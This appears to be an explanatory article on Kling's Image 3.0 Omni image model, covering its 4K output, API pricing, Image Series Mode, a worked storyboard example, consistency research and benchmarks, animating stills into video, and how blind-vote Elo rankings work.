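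- They could ask for a scene with many small signs, each with different wording. Letters 12 pixels tall at 4K would be 3 pixels tall at 1K, too small to read. Correct lettering would rule out a refining stage that works only from a 1K picture, though not one that also uses the prompt.
- They could generate the same prompt from the same seed (the number that sets the starting noise) at each size. A 4K picture that matched the 1K version almost exactly would suggest that both came from the same small picture.

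Developers cannot currently run the seed test. Kling describes a seed setting in its March post, but the Omni API reference has no field for one. Runware returns a seed with each picture but lists no way to choose it.

No outside test of Kling's native 4K claim appears to have been published. *What is Kling 3.0 Image* (2026), a review by the reseller Overchat, repeats the claim, calling Omni a native 4K generator whose pictures are ready to print without upscaling. Omni clearly has a 4K setting, but how it produces the pixels remains unknown.

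### Price and waiting time

Kling charges developers $0.028 for an Omni picture at 1K or 2K and $0.056 at 4K, according to prices the company checked on 29 May 2026. Image 3.0 costs $0.028 at both of its sizes. Runware charges the same for both models.

1K and 2K images cost the same through the API, but 1K is the default. A developer who leaves out the resolution setting therefore gets a quarter of the pixels for the same price.

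Large customers can pay less by buying units in advance. A spring 2026 copy of Kling AI's price list, *Video Generation API*, also covers images. An image uses 8 units at 1K or 2K and 16 at 4K. The smallest standard package costs $350 for 100,000 units, enough for 6,250 images at 4K, with no discount. The largest costs $5,040 and lowers the price of a 4K image to about 4.5 cents. Units in both packages expire after 180 days.

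The app charges in credits instead. Kling says in its August guide that the cost depends on the resolution and on whether the user turns on series mode, but it gives no amounts.

Published waiting times are not broken down by resolution. Alibaba Cloud's estimate of one to two minutes covers both models and every size, and its 23-second sample job was at 1K. BudgetPixel's *Kling Image 3.0 Omni*, a reseller's page, gives a median of 36 seconds, but lists it under "Kling v3", separately from Omni, so the figure may not include any 4K pictures. A developer with a deadline would have to time 4K requests, preferably at different times of day, since the wait includes time in the queue.

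### When 4K is worth paying for

In its August guide, Kling recommends 1K for social media and quick ideas, 2K for portfolios and websites, and 4K for film boards and posters. This is a sensible starting point, but the right choice depends on the picture's final size and viewing distance.

An A3 poster measures about 11.7 by 16.5 inches, and printers often ask for 300 pixels per inch. A 3:4 portrait from Omni that fills the height of the sheet is slightly too wide, so the designer trims the sides. The print then has 286 pixels per inch at 4K, 141 at 2K and 71 at 1K.

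A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one sixtieth of a degree apart. At a distance of *D* inches, a print therefore needs about 3,438/*D* pixels per inch for individual pixels to be invisible. The 4K poster looks fully sharp from 12 inches, where someone might hold a leaflet to read it. The 2K version looks that sharp from about 24 inches, and the 1K version from about four feet. So 4K makes sense for a menu or a product sheet that people hold, but few customers would see the difference on a poster behind a shop counter.

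4K matters less often on screens, because a 2K widescreen picture has more pixels than a full-HD display can show. 4K output helps on a 4K monitor or when a designer wants to crop. A crop covering a quarter of a 4K picture's area has as many pixels as a whole 2K picture.

Kling also suggests brainstorming at low resolution and switching to 4K for the final version. For API customers, nine drafts at 2K and one final picture at 4K cost about 31 cents, while nine pictures at 4K cost 50 cents. But running the same prompt again at 4K will produce a different picture, because the API has no way to reuse a seed. The user can instead upload the chosen draft as a reference and ask for the same image at 4K, then check that faces and lettering have not changed.

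A 4K result can be too large to reuse as a reference, because Kling limits reference images to 10 MB. Alibaba Cloud delivers images as PNG files, which lose no detail but are large. A square 4K image is about 50 MB before compression, and a detailed photograph at that size will often still exceed 10 MB as a PNG. Converting it to a high-quality JPEG usually brings it under the limit.

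## How Image Series Mode makes a connected set

Omni can return four pictures as a batch of separate attempts or as a series of connected shots. The user normally keeps the best picture from a batch, but needs every picture in a series.

This makes a series harder to get right. Suppose, for illustration, that each picture had a 90% chance of being good enough, regardless of the others. A batch of four would almost always contain at least one usable picture, but all four pictures in a series would be good enough only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and all nine in a longer series only 39% of the time.

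### Settings for a batch and a series

In Kling's app, the user turns on Image Series Mode and chooses either a fixed number of pictures or "Auto". In the API, the choice depends on the `result_type` field, which Kling AI documents in its Omni reference.

| | Batch | Series |
|---|---|---|
| `result_type` | `single` (the default) | `series` |
| Field for the number of pictures | `n` | `series_amount` |
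| Allowed values | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9, or `auto` |
| Default | 1 | 4 |
| Where the results appear | `images` | `series_images`, in numbered order |

Each mode ignores the other's number field, so setting the wrong one is an easy mistake to miss. A sample series request from Alibaba Cloud sets `n` to 4, although according to the same page `n` works only in single-image mode. The sample should still produce four pictures, because four is also the default for a series. A developer who copied it and changed `n` to 6 would probably still get four.

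Kling's own series sample mistakenly sends the request to the Image 3.0 endpoint instead of the Omni one. Developers also have to name kling-v3-omni in the request, since the Omni endpoint defaults to Image O1.

With `auto`, the software chooses the number of pictures based on the content of the request. Each picture counts towards the account's limit on simultaneous work, so a customer with a low limit may prefer a fixed number, as may anyone who has already written a shot list. Alibaba Cloud does not list the automatic option.

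All images in a series share the same prompt, resolution and aspect ratio. A user can't ask for a widescreen first shot and a portrait second shot, or attach a reference image to the third shot alone. Any instruction for a particular shot has to go in the prompt.

A series doesn't have to tell a story. In its February guide, Kling AI also suggests using the mode for brand designs, wallpapers and changing the shape of many pictures at once. The API sample requests a cover for each of two saved characters, in the style of a reference picture. Those covers should look alike, but their order doesn't matter.

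### Starting from text, one image or several

A user can start a series from text alone, from one image or from several. With text alone, the model has to invent the characters and keep them the same in every image. One image can set the appearance of a character or a product, and several can set the appearance of two characters and the place where they meet.

Series mode may not work from text alone on every service that offers Kling. Kling's guide lists text as a starting point, and its API treats reference images as optional. But *Generate Images with Omni* says series mode on that seller's service needs at least one reference image or element. All five series examples in Kling's guide also use references. A user without a suitable picture can generate a single image first and build the series from that.

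The examples also differ in how much of the story the user supplies. For a car advertisement, the prompt lists six shots, labelled S1 to S6, including a woman checking her watch at a villa and a view of the ocean from a cliff. For a fight between two rival leaders, the prompt names the fighters and the winning side but leaves the individual shots to the model. Another example starts from a single picture, and the model has to predict what happens next in six frames. The open prompts are good for finding ideas, but they give the user little basis for calling a frame wrong. A film crew or an advertiser with an agreed plan would therefore do better with a list of shots.

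Besides the action, each item in the list can specify the composition, lighting, depth of field (how much of the scene is in focus from front to back) and shot size, from a long shot that includes the surroundings to an extreme close-up. Kling's guide demonstrates these controls mainly on single pictures and hardly uses them in its series prompts, so there is little evidence of how well Omni follows different camera instructions for each shot in a set.

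The 2,500-character prompt limit would leave about 275 characters for each shot in a nine-shot series, and fewer once the prompt has described the cast and setting.

### A courier in four shots

Suppose a director wants a storyboard in which a courier in a red coat crosses a rainy market and delivers a parcel. The director has a full-length photograph of the actor in her coat and another of the market. The request would use these settings:

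| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `model_name` | `kling-v3-omni` |
| `image_list` | First, the courier; second, the market |
| `resolution` | `2k` |
| `result_type` | `series` |
| `series_amount` | `4` |
| `aspect_ratio` | `16:9` |

The prompt could read:

> Four-shot storyboard of one continuous scene. The courier is the woman in `<<<image_1>>>` in every shot, with the same face, short black hair and red hooded coat. She carries one shoebox-sized parcel in brown paper with white string. The place is the open-air market in `<<<image_2>>>`, in steady rain and grey late-afternoon light. She travels from left to right.
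>
> S1: Long shot, eye level, everything in focus. She enters at the left with the parcel under one arm. A green door is visible far off at the right.
>
> S2: Mid shot from the side, blurred background. She hurries right between two stalls, bending over the parcel to keep it dry.
>
> S3: Close-up in profile. She faces right and knocks on the green door, with the parcel held against her chest.
>
> S4: Mid shot. The door is open and warm light comes out. An old man in a grey cardigan stands in the doorway at the right, holding the parcel. Her hands are empty.

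The opening describes what should stay the same, and the numbered lines describe what changes. Without details of the parcel's size, paper and string, the model could draw four different parcels that all fit the prompt.

Frame 1 should show the whole market and the route to the door, because the story needs the door later. *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a system draws a fireplace in the first scene of a Santa Claus story so that the room does not have to change when a later scene needs it.

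Frame 2 should be a closer view of the courier in the same market. The stalls need to look like the ones in frame 1, even though the shot is from the side. In frame 3 the market is almost out of view, so her face, coat and parcel have to link the picture to the others. A small error in her face that went unnoticed in the long shot will be obvious here.

Frame 4 has the most changes. A second person appears, the door is open, there is a new light source, and the parcel has changed hands. The most common mistake may be showing two parcels, one in the old man's hands and one still in hers.

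### Checking the set

Four attractive pictures can still make a bad storyboard, so it helps to check one thing at a time across the whole set.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Face | The courier looks like the woman in the reference photograph, and like herself in the other frames. |
| Clothing | The coat keeps its hood, length and buttons. Rain may darken the cloth. |
| Props | There is one parcel, with the same size, paper and string. The door keeps its colour and handle. |
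| Direction | She travels or faces right in frames 1 to 3. If she faced left in frame 2, she would seem to have turned back. |
| Light | The daylight stays grey and comes from a consistent direction. The warm light begins only when the door opens. |
| Story order | Someone who has not read the prompt can put the shuffled frames in the right order. |

Researchers use similar checks. *DynaVieW* (2026) selects the pictures that should contain a particular character and asks an AI model whether the character's appearance matches. It repeats this for each character and reports the share of positive answers. It compares places in a similar way, and asks once whether the whole storyboard has a consistent style.

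Comparing each frame only with the one before it can miss a gradual change, such as a courier's hair getting slightly longer in every picture. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four frames and 36 for nine, so someone checking by eye could compare each frame with the reference photograph instead.

The API has no setting for redoing one frame of a finished series. The director can rerun the whole series, which would cost about 11 cents at 2K if Kling charges its usual rate for each picture. But the second run might fix the parcel and spoil a face that was right the first time. It may be better to request a single replacement image, using the original photographs and the successful frames as references.

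### How a model can keep the pictures consistent

Kuaishou has not explained how Image Series Mode works, though in its August guide Kling AI credits a "consistency engine" and says the model remembers the main characters and items. Published research describes several ways to keep a set of images consistent, and a single system can combine them.

**Sharing attention between pictures.** In an ordinary batch, the patches of one picture do not exchange information with those of another. If *Q*, *K* and *V* are the attention tables introduced earlier, the result for picture *i* is

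*O*ᵢ = softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*ᵢᵀ / √*d*) *V*ᵢ

The softmax function turns each patch's comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and those weights determine how much the patch takes from each row of *V*. To connect four pictures, a system can stack their *K* and *V* tables:

*O*ᵢ = softmax(*Q*ᵢ[*K*₁; *K*₂; *K*₃; *K*₄]ᵀ / √*d*) [*V*₁; *V*₂; *V*₃; *V*₄]

A patch of the red coat in frame 3 can now use information from the coat in frames 1, 2 and 4 while the model generates all four pictures. *DreamStory* (2024) explains that this helps because attention among a picture's patches strongly influences appearance, while attention between patches and words influences layout and can show where a subject is.

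Four square 2K pictures together have as many tokens as one 4K picture. Full attention across all four takes more computation because it needs four times as many comparisons as attention within each picture separately.

Shared attention can also spread features to the wrong subject. According to *DreamStory*, every subject in a new picture can draw on every reference, so the old man might end up in a red coat. Backgrounds can also leak into subjects. *EmoStory* (2026) shows a rabbit with a collapsed face and distorted limbs as a result.

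The usual remedy is to restrict which patches can share information. ConsiStory, as *Consistent Story Generation* (2025) describes it, uses the attention between words and patches to find the subject in one picture, then carries only the subject's features into later ones. *StorySync* (2025) makes a mask of the subject in a similar way. *Storybooth* (2025) plans where each character will be and lets a patch exchange information only with areas that show the same character. This should keep the coat off the old man if the system has correctly located each person. A handover is probably difficult, because two people's hands meet around one object.

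Another approach is to generate all the panels in one context. *Consistent Story Generation* describes a method called 1Prompt1Story, which joins all the scene descriptions into a single prompt. When the system draws a particular scene, it gives that scene's words more weight. If the weighting is too weak, events from one scene could appear in another, such as an open door in the frame where the courier is still knocking.

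Pictures can also be connected by generating them on a shared canvas. *Match-and-Fuse* (2025) relies on the finding that image models tend to make pictures consistent with each other when they appear on one canvas. It generates the pictures in pairs and combines the results across the set. This avoids the loss of resolution from cutting up a two-by-two grid, where each picture gets only a quarter of the pixels. *Match-and-Fuse* starts from an existing set of pictures and keeps their layouts, so it is closer to Kling's batch editing than to creating a new storyboard.

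A system can also draw the pictures one at a time, using each as a guide for the next. According to *Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024), early versions trained on cartoon datasets. One used a visual memory of characters and backgrounds, and another used the earlier captions and pictures directly.

This method suits stories in which each event depends on the one before, but errors can build up from frame to frame, as they do in repeated edits. Places are also a problem, because when a story returns to a room five shots after leaving it, the previous frame doesn't show what the room looked like.

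Mondal and colleagues designed their system, also called CANVAS, to address both problems. It first reads the whole story and plans what each character wears, where each shot takes place and what state each object is in. In their main example, a woman changes from a blue dress into a security jacket and back, while a thief steals a golden artefact from a museum. The plan records that the display case must be empty after the theft.

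CANVAS then generates the shots in order. For each one, it retrieves saved pictures of the characters in the right clothes and either the previous frame or an earlier view of the same place. It generates several candidates and uses an AI model to answer questions about each, such as whether the artefact is still in its case. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate and updates its saved pictures. Generating more than three candidates brought little further improvement.

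Mondal and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure their importance, using scores that appear to be out of five. Without the fixed picture of each character, average character consistency fell from 4.24 to 2.59. Without reuse of backgrounds, the score for background consistency between neighbouring shots fell from 4.94 to 2.12. Removing the plan for future scenes barely affected that score, but the score for props fell from 4.73 to 3.55. The drop in character consistency is good evidence for supplying a reference photograph of the courier, even though Kling's system may work differently.

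The evidence for which method Omni uses is weak. Because it can set the number of pictures itself, some part of the system probably interprets the request and divides it into shots before it generates any images. The Kling team's earlier Omni video model used a language model to rewrite prompts, which could do this job.

Outsiders could learn more from the typical failures. They could generate many nine-frame series and measure how much the face in each frame differs from the face in frame 1. If the difference grew steadily, that would suggest that Omni works frame by frame. If the later frames were no worse than the early ones, but clothes often spread from one character to another, shared attention would be more likely. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because a frame-by-frame system that keeps returning to the original reference might also drift very little.

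### What benchmarks have found

There is no single accepted test of a connected set. *Why Settle for One?* (2025) scores sets on identity, style and logic, with an emphasis that depends on the task. For example, it scores character pictures mainly on identity, and pictures of a process mainly on whether the steps make sense. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026) reports that cartoon stories still have no standard benchmark for character consistency. The paper's own benchmark has only six characters, with stories at three levels of difficulty, and the study made more than 160 runs.

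The results most relevant to storyboards come from Mondal and colleagues. Their HardContinuityBench is a small set of stories, written with GPT-5.2, in which places reappear after long gaps, people change clothes and objects go out of view. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the pictures. The five methods tested all used the same Gemini image generator, so differences in their scores come mainly from how each method kept the pictures consistent.

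| Method | Background, neighbouring shots | Background, returning later | Props | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoStudio | 3.05 | 3.18 | 2.90 | 3.42 |
| Story2Board | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.23 | 4.06 |
| Story-Iter | 3.65 | 3.65 | 2.56 | 4.29 |
| Gemini, given the previous frame and a character picture | 4.48 | 3.83 | 4.06 | 4.39 |
| CANVAS | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.91 |

All five methods did better on characters than on props. Story-Iter kept people fairly consistent but did poorly with their belongings, which could be a problem for a story about a parcel. The Gemini row shows the weakness of relying on the previous frame. Backgrounds stayed consistent from one shot to the next, but much less so when the story returned to an earlier location.

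CANVAS's lead calls for some caution because its developers also designed the test and the scoring. They repeated the grading with GPT-5 in case a Gemini model favoured Gemini's pictures. They also asked 15 people to compare storyboards side by side, and CANVAS won 68.3% of the comparisons with its strongest rival. Its advantage nearly disappears on an older measure, ViStoryBench-Lite's automatic score for how similar a character looks across the generated pictures. CANVAS and Story-Iter tied at 0.71 on that benchmark's 20 stories.

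A high consistency score can also hide a failure to tell the story. Four copies of the same picture would be perfectly consistent. *LogiStory* (2026) gives results on ViStoryBench-Lite that show a milder form of this problem:

| Model | Consistent style | Consistent characters | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story-Adapter | 70.0 | 62.6 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 73.1 | 89.3 |
| LogiStory | 64.6 | 69.4 | 92.2 |
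| Gemini 2.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 | 76.1 |

Story-Adapter had the most consistent style but by far the worst match with the prompt. A user judging only by whether the pictures looked alike might have chosen it over GPT-4o.

Consistency remained a problem in a larger test from September 2026. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 900 page-to-page transitions from children's books to test how well models could continue each story with a picture, narration and speech. The models' clearest weaknesses were image generation and visual continuity.

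There appear to be no published independent benchmark results for Omni's series mode. Neither table above includes Kling, so Kling's claim that characters and settings "remain identical" across a series is untested.

A fair test would also have to account for the limit of nine pictures. A longer story requires a second request that uses frames from the first as references. The set then depends on earlier output, as it does in a frame-by-frame system, even if Omni generates each group of nine together. Including the original photographs in every request should reduce the drift.

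## How the stills become video

The courier's four pictures show how the delivery should look, and Kling's video models can animate them. Making the stills first saves money because a mistake costs much less to fix in a picture than in a clip.

Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) lists silent video at 6 credits per second at 720p and 8 at 1080p, and video with sound at 9 and 12. Resellers charge in dollars. fal's *How to Use Kling 3.0 Pro in 2026 Like a Pro* lists the Pro (1080p) version at $0.112 per second for silent video and $0.168 with sound, and GMI Cloud's *Kling V3 Image to Video* lists the 720p version at $0.084 and $0.126. All four prices work out at 1.4 cents per credit, so the resellers probably follow Kling's own scale. At these prices, a silent five-second clip at 1080p costs 56 cents, as much as 20 stills from Image 3.0 Omni at 2K.

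Stills are also easier to check. A five-second clip has 120 frames, and a button could vanish from the courier's coat in any of them. If the coat is wrong in a still, the director can correct it with one instruction before paying for any video. Video 3.0 Omni can edit a finished clip in a similar way, but at 1080p this costs 16 credits per second, twice as much as making a new silent clip.

A still can't show whether the movement will work, though. The courier may look fine in mid-stride and then slide across the wet ground when the clip starts. The director needs a cheap video draft to check this. *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了* (数字生命卡兹克, 2026), a hands-on review of the later Kling 4.0 video model, recommends its cheaper Flash version for drafts and a larger model for the final clip.

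### Four ways to use a picture

Video 3.0 accepts a start frame, alone or with an end frame. Video 3.0 Omni also accepts reference images and a reference video. Both models can combine a start frame with saved elements.

| Route | What the pictures fix | What the model invents | Where drift is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start frame | The first frame and the shape of the picture | All movement, and anything the still does not show | Faces that turn towards the camera, and places that come into view later |
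| Start and end frames | The first and last frames | Everything in between | The middle of the clip, especially if the two stills disagree |
| Reference images | The general look of people, objects and places | The composition, the camera movement and every frame | Likeness, and the layout of the setting |
| Start frame with elements | The first frame, and the look of up to three saved subjects | Movement, and the unseen parts of the setting | The setting, or a subject whose element does not match the still |

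The last column is an inference from what each kind of input contains. Kling has not published measurements of drift for each route.

When a still is used as the start frame, a common design is to give the video model the still's latent grid as the opening of the clip. The model then generates the rest from noise, using attention to draw on the still. Phil writes in *Generate Multi-Shot Videos with Kling 3.0 Standard Video in Kaiber Canvas*, a help page for another creative tool, that Kling's model keeps the look, layout and details of the image while adding motion.

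Animating a still works best when the camera moves little, because most of what the viewer sees is already in the still. Kling AI's guide shows a harder case, in which the camera travels around to the front of a girl, who lifts her head and smiles. If the still hides part of her face, the model has to make that part up. The guide compares a clip made from the start frame alone with one that also uses an element, but a single comparison can't show how often the element solves the problem.

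When a video is made from a start frame and an end frame, the end frame sets where the movement finishes. A sample from Alibaba Cloud starts with a black cat at eye level and ends with a view from above, so the model has to generate the camera's rise between the two. Kling does not accept an end frame without a start frame.

This route suits one continuous shot. Neighbouring frames from a storyboard often make a poor pair, because a film would cut between them. With the courier's first two stills, the model would have to move the camera from a long shot of the market to a closer view from the side in a few seconds.

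Stills used as reference images don't have to appear in the clip. Runware describes them as overall visual guidance, in contrast to frame images, which fix a particular moment. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026) gives a limit of seven images and elements combined, or four if the request also includes a video. The user chooses the clip's aspect ratio, whereas a clip with a start frame takes its aspect ratio from that still.

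Using stills as references is useful when they show the right people and place but not the right opening for the video. However, the video may not keep a composition the director has carefully corrected.

A start frame can be combined with elements, whose extra angles can supply details the frame doesn't show, such as the back of a coat or the other side of a face. An element can also carry a voice. Its pictures should match the start frame. If a courier wears a blue jacket in her element but a different one in the start frame, the model has conflicting sources for her clothes.

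Elements can help with places too. Users of Kling in Adobe's Firefly software can label an element as a character, an item or a location, according to Adobe's guide *Generate videos using Kling*.

### From an image series to a multi-shot clip

A multi-shot clip contains cuts. It can have up to six shots and last up to 15 seconds in total. Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Multi-Shot* (2026) describes two modes. In automatic mode, the model plans the shots from one prompt, and it may use a single shot if that suits the scene better. In custom mode, the user writes a separate prompt for each shot and sets its length.

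The API limits each of these prompts to 512 characters. Every shot must last at least one second, and the lengths must add up to the length of the clip.

Kling's API has no field for passing a whole series from Image Series Mode to the video model. Image 3.0 Omni returns separate picture files, and the user has to assign each one to a shot by hand. In a sample café scene from Kling AI's *Omni-Video*, the API reference for Video 3.0 Omni, the prompt for the first shot contains the tag for image 1, and the prompt for the second contains the tag for image 2. A developer could write a program to insert the tags, but would still have to specify which picture belongs to which shot. A nine-picture series would need more than one clip, because it exceeds the limits of six shots and seven references.

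A tagged picture is only a reference. The third still can guide the third shot without appearing in it, so the shot's framing may differ from the still's.

The sources are less clear on whether a multi-shot clip can begin from an exact start frame. Kling AI says in the API reference that multi-shot mode does not support "start & end frames", but the Video 3.0 guide shows multi-shot clips made from one image, and Firefly offers multi-shot while requiring a first frame. The restriction probably applies only to using both frames together. Even if a start frame works, it fixes only the opening of the first shot.

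Kling 4.0, the video model that followed in October 2026, is better suited to a set of stills. According to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*, it accepts up to ten keyframes, which are pictures that fix chosen moments in a clip, and generates up to 30 seconds of video at once. It also accepts a storyboard or a grid of pictures as a reference. According to Kling AI's *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026), the new image model makes up to ten images from one prompt, so one set could supply all the keyframes for a clip.

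### Animating the courier

The director can animate the four stills separately or use them as references for one multi-shot clip. Saving the courier as an element first helps in both cases. Her photograph can serve as the front view if it shows her face clearly, and the profile in still 3 can provide another angle.

The table shows both plans for a 15-second sequence. In the multi-shot plan, the stills and the element take up five of the seven references.

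| Shot | Length | Pictures for a separate clip | Prompt in a multi-shot clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | Still 1 as start frame | Long shot, framed like `<<<image_1>>>`. `<<<element_1>>>` walks right through the rainy market with the parcel. |
| 2 | 3 s | Still 2 as start frame | Mid shot from the side, framed like `<<<image_2>>>`. `<<<element_1>>>` hurries right, bending over the parcel. |
| 3 | 3 s | Still 3 as start frame | Close-up in profile, framed like `<<<image_3>>>`. `<<<element_1>>>` knocks twice on the green door. |
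| 4 | 5 s | A new still as start frame, still 4 as end frame | Mid shot, framed like `<<<image_4>>>`. `<<<element_1>>>` holds out the parcel. The old man takes it, and she lowers her empty hands. |

Shot 4 needs an extra picture because still 4 shows the scene after the old man has taken the parcel. A clip that began there would miss the handover. The director can edit still 4 so that the courier is holding out the parcel and the man's hands are empty, then use the edited version as the start frame and the original as the end frame. In the multi-shot version, the director has to describe the handover in the prompt. The reference still shows the parcel in the man's hands, so he may already have it when the shot begins.

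Separate clips also keep errors from building up, because each one starts from a still that the director has checked. But the clips may not match where they join. The rain could get heavier at a cut, or the courier could suddenly walk faster. If each clip has its own sound, the market noise may also change abruptly. The simplest fix for the sound is to make silent clips and lay one recording of rain over all of them.

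The director could match the picture more closely by using the previous clip as a reference and the next still as the start frame. Alibaba Cloud lists this combination for Video 3.0 Omni. The reference clip must last 3 to 10 seconds. The result has no sound and costs twice as much per second as an ordinary silent clip. Alibaba Cloud does not list a version with an end frame, so the method would not work for shot 4 as planned.

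A multi-shot clip has one soundtrack, and its light and weather are more likely to stay the same. It also allows shots of one or two seconds, while a separate clip lasts at least three. (An editor can trim the longer clip but still pays for all of it.)

The two plans cost almost the same if everything works the first time:

| | Four clips | One multi-shot clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2K stills | 5 for $0.14 | 4 for $0.11 |
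| 15 seconds of silent 1080p video | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| **Total, silent** | **$1.82** | **$1.79** |
| **Total, with sound** | **$2.66** | **$2.63** |

The image prices come from Kling. It officially charges 120 credits for 15 seconds of silent video, or 180 with sound, and the table converts these credits to dollars using the resellers' prices.

Failed attempts make a bigger difference. Suppose each shot has a 70% chance of being good enough, independently of the others. With separate clips, the director repeats only the failures, so the silent video costs $2.40 on average (1.68 ÷ 0.7). A multi-shot clip has only a 24% chance of getting all four shots right (0.7⁴), which raises the average cost to about $7. An editor could reduce that to about $3.74 by combining good shots from different attempts, but the light and sound might not match.

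Four separate clips work better for this sequence because the handover needs exact start and end frames, and one soundtrack can easily cover the silent market scenes. Multi-shot would make more sense for a conversation between the courier and the old man, where continuous sound matters more. Multi-shot is also a quick way to test the pacing, and a silent 720p draft of the whole sequence costs $1.26.

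### What a 4K still adds

A widescreen 4K still has about eight times as many pixels as a 1080p video frame and 18 times as many as a 720p one, so most of its detail can't appear in the clip. A 2K still has twice as many pixels as a 1080p frame, which is usually enough for a start frame.

The exception is a still that the director plans to crop. A 1080p frame is only about a third as wide as a 4K widescreen still, so the director could crop a closer view of the courier from a 4K version of still 1 and use it to start another clip with exactly the same face and coat. The larger size also helps with vertical video for phones. A full-height vertical crop is 1,728 by 3,072 pixels at 4K, well above the 1,080 by 1,920 of a 1080p vertical video, but only 864 by 1,536 at 2K.

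4K stills became more useful on 23 April 2026, when Kling added 4K output to the Video 3.0 models. A 4K video frame has twice as many pixels as a 2K still, so with a 2K start frame the model has to make up some of the fine detail. A 4K still has more than enough pixels, though it may need converting to fit the upload limit.

4K video costs much more. GMI Cloud charges $0.42 per second, or $6.30 for the courier sequence. Five 4K stills bring the total to $6.58.

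In Barchart's *Kling AI Unveils Industry-First Native 4K Mode to Support Cinematic-Level Output*, Kling also claims that 4K mode keeps a character looking the same and preserves the details of the reference image. In an article about early users, Kling AI (2026) quotes Wonder Studios, which makes music videos and commercials, as saying that upscalers tend to change characters. That is plausible, because upscalers have to guess at fine detail, but the evidence is a customer's opinion in Kling's own publicity, with no measured comparison.

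### Productions that used Kling

Several productions have used Kling's video models, but the published accounts do not show that their stills came from Image 3.0 or Image 3.0 Omni.

The clearest example of starting from pictures is *Born of the Tide*, an AI-generated feature film. Its animation director, Cao Han, told Kling AI that some competing models accepted detailed input images but turned them into generic 3D animation, losing facial features and fabric texture. Cao said Kling kept the colours and textures better. The account does not name the software that made the input images.

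Jon Erwin, creator of the television series *House of David*, said the production had used Kling since its first season. The advertising studio Obsidian combines Kling's 4K clips with its own tool for increasing colour depth. The production company Tool praised the sharpness of logos and fine detail. These comments are evidence that professionals use Kling for video, but they include little about how the teams made their stills.

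Some companies combine the whole process in one product. Wondershare's ReelMate takes a script, creates characters and other assets, makes a storyboard and then generates the video with Kling and other models. Wondershare reports that storyboards now take a tenth of the effort, though Kling's article doesn't explain how the company measured this.

More recent examples use Kling 4.0. Kim Sung-su, who directed the South Korean film *12.12: The Day*, used a test version for *Worm Train*, a short film in which passengers share a crowded carriage with giant insects. 杨 reports that the makers of *MINIBOTS*, an independent animation, used references to plan action and camera movement.

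The reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 used the method on a smaller scale, giving Kling 4.0 one picture of a person and one of a city and asking for a chase in which the person crashes into a fruit stall. The result was good enough to show a cardboard box bending under the runner's weight. For a fight in a lift, the reviewer made both reference pictures with AI but did not name the model. The tests used tens of thousands of credits in one evening, so experimenting with video can be expensive even with prepared stills.

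### Using Kling through other tools

Adobe Firefly offers Kling Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni alongside models from other companies. A user can make a still elsewhere, upload it as the first frame, and crop or edit it before generating a clip. Adobe's June 2026 guide lists 720p and 1080p, but not 4K, and a limit of five shots per clip instead of Kling's six. Adobe offers Kling only to individual subscribers, not on team or enterprise plans.

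Firefly's video editor accepts a last frame as well as a first. According to Adobe's newer product page for Kling AI, users can also supply frames between the two. Adobe advises users to break a script into short clips and combine them on the timeline.

Runware and Magnific also each sell 4K as a separate version of Video 3.0 Omni. Magnific's *Kling 3 Omni integration* uses image tags in the form `@Image1`, so prompts written for Kling's API need editing.

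## How the image models were received and ranked

Most coverage of the February launch was about video. Kling devoted one short paragraph of its press release to the two image models, and Bernama and The Decoder mentioned only video in the headlines of their launch reports. Two weeks later, the reseller Overchat wrote that many people had missed the new image models.

Kling's video models were also more newsworthy than its image models. Kling 3.0 Pro led a blind-vote ranking of text-to-video models in late February, according to *可灵为何开始发力“图片”？* (陈, 2026), a TMTPost analysis of Kling's business. The image models had no comparable success.

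### Reviews of the 3.0 models

Overchat also tested Omni. Because the site earns money when people use the model, its criticisms carry more weight than its praise.

The reviewer asked for several pictures, including a car poster, a film poster and a menu, but the article doesn't give the full prompts. The car poster had strong contrast and realistic reflections, and the film poster had a bold layout and good skin texture. The main fault was spelling, with quite a few typos in longer text. The reviewer first calls short text fine but later says it had mistakes too.

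Overchat preferred Google's Nano Banana Pro overall, because it was better at text and at refining a picture over several rounds of conversation. Kling's pictures were more vivid, like good phone photographs. Overchat also called Omni faster and cheaper, but gave no timings.

Working artists do not seem to have reviewed the 3.0 image models in detail. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test by 13 production professionals for Everypixel, which has its own image-generation service. The summary mentions GPT Image 2, Qwen Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2, but not Kling. The Chinese hands-on reviews, published in November, covered the next model, Image 4.0. The best outside evidence on 3.0 therefore comes from blind votes.

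### How votes become a rating

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the most useful leaderboard for this purpose. *Image Generators in the Arena*, written when the board was new, describes the method. The company picks two models at random and gives both the same prompt. A voter sees the two pictures and chooses one without knowing which model made which. For editing, both models also start from the same input picture.

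The votes become an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should win a share *P* of their contests:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance, and one with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance. In the simplest version of the system, the winner of each vote gains *K*(1 − *P*) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where *K* is a constant and *P* is the chance the winner had before the vote. If *K* is 10, a model with a 17% chance gains 8.3 points if it wins and drops only 1.7 if it loses. Over thousands of votes, the ratings settle near values that match the results.

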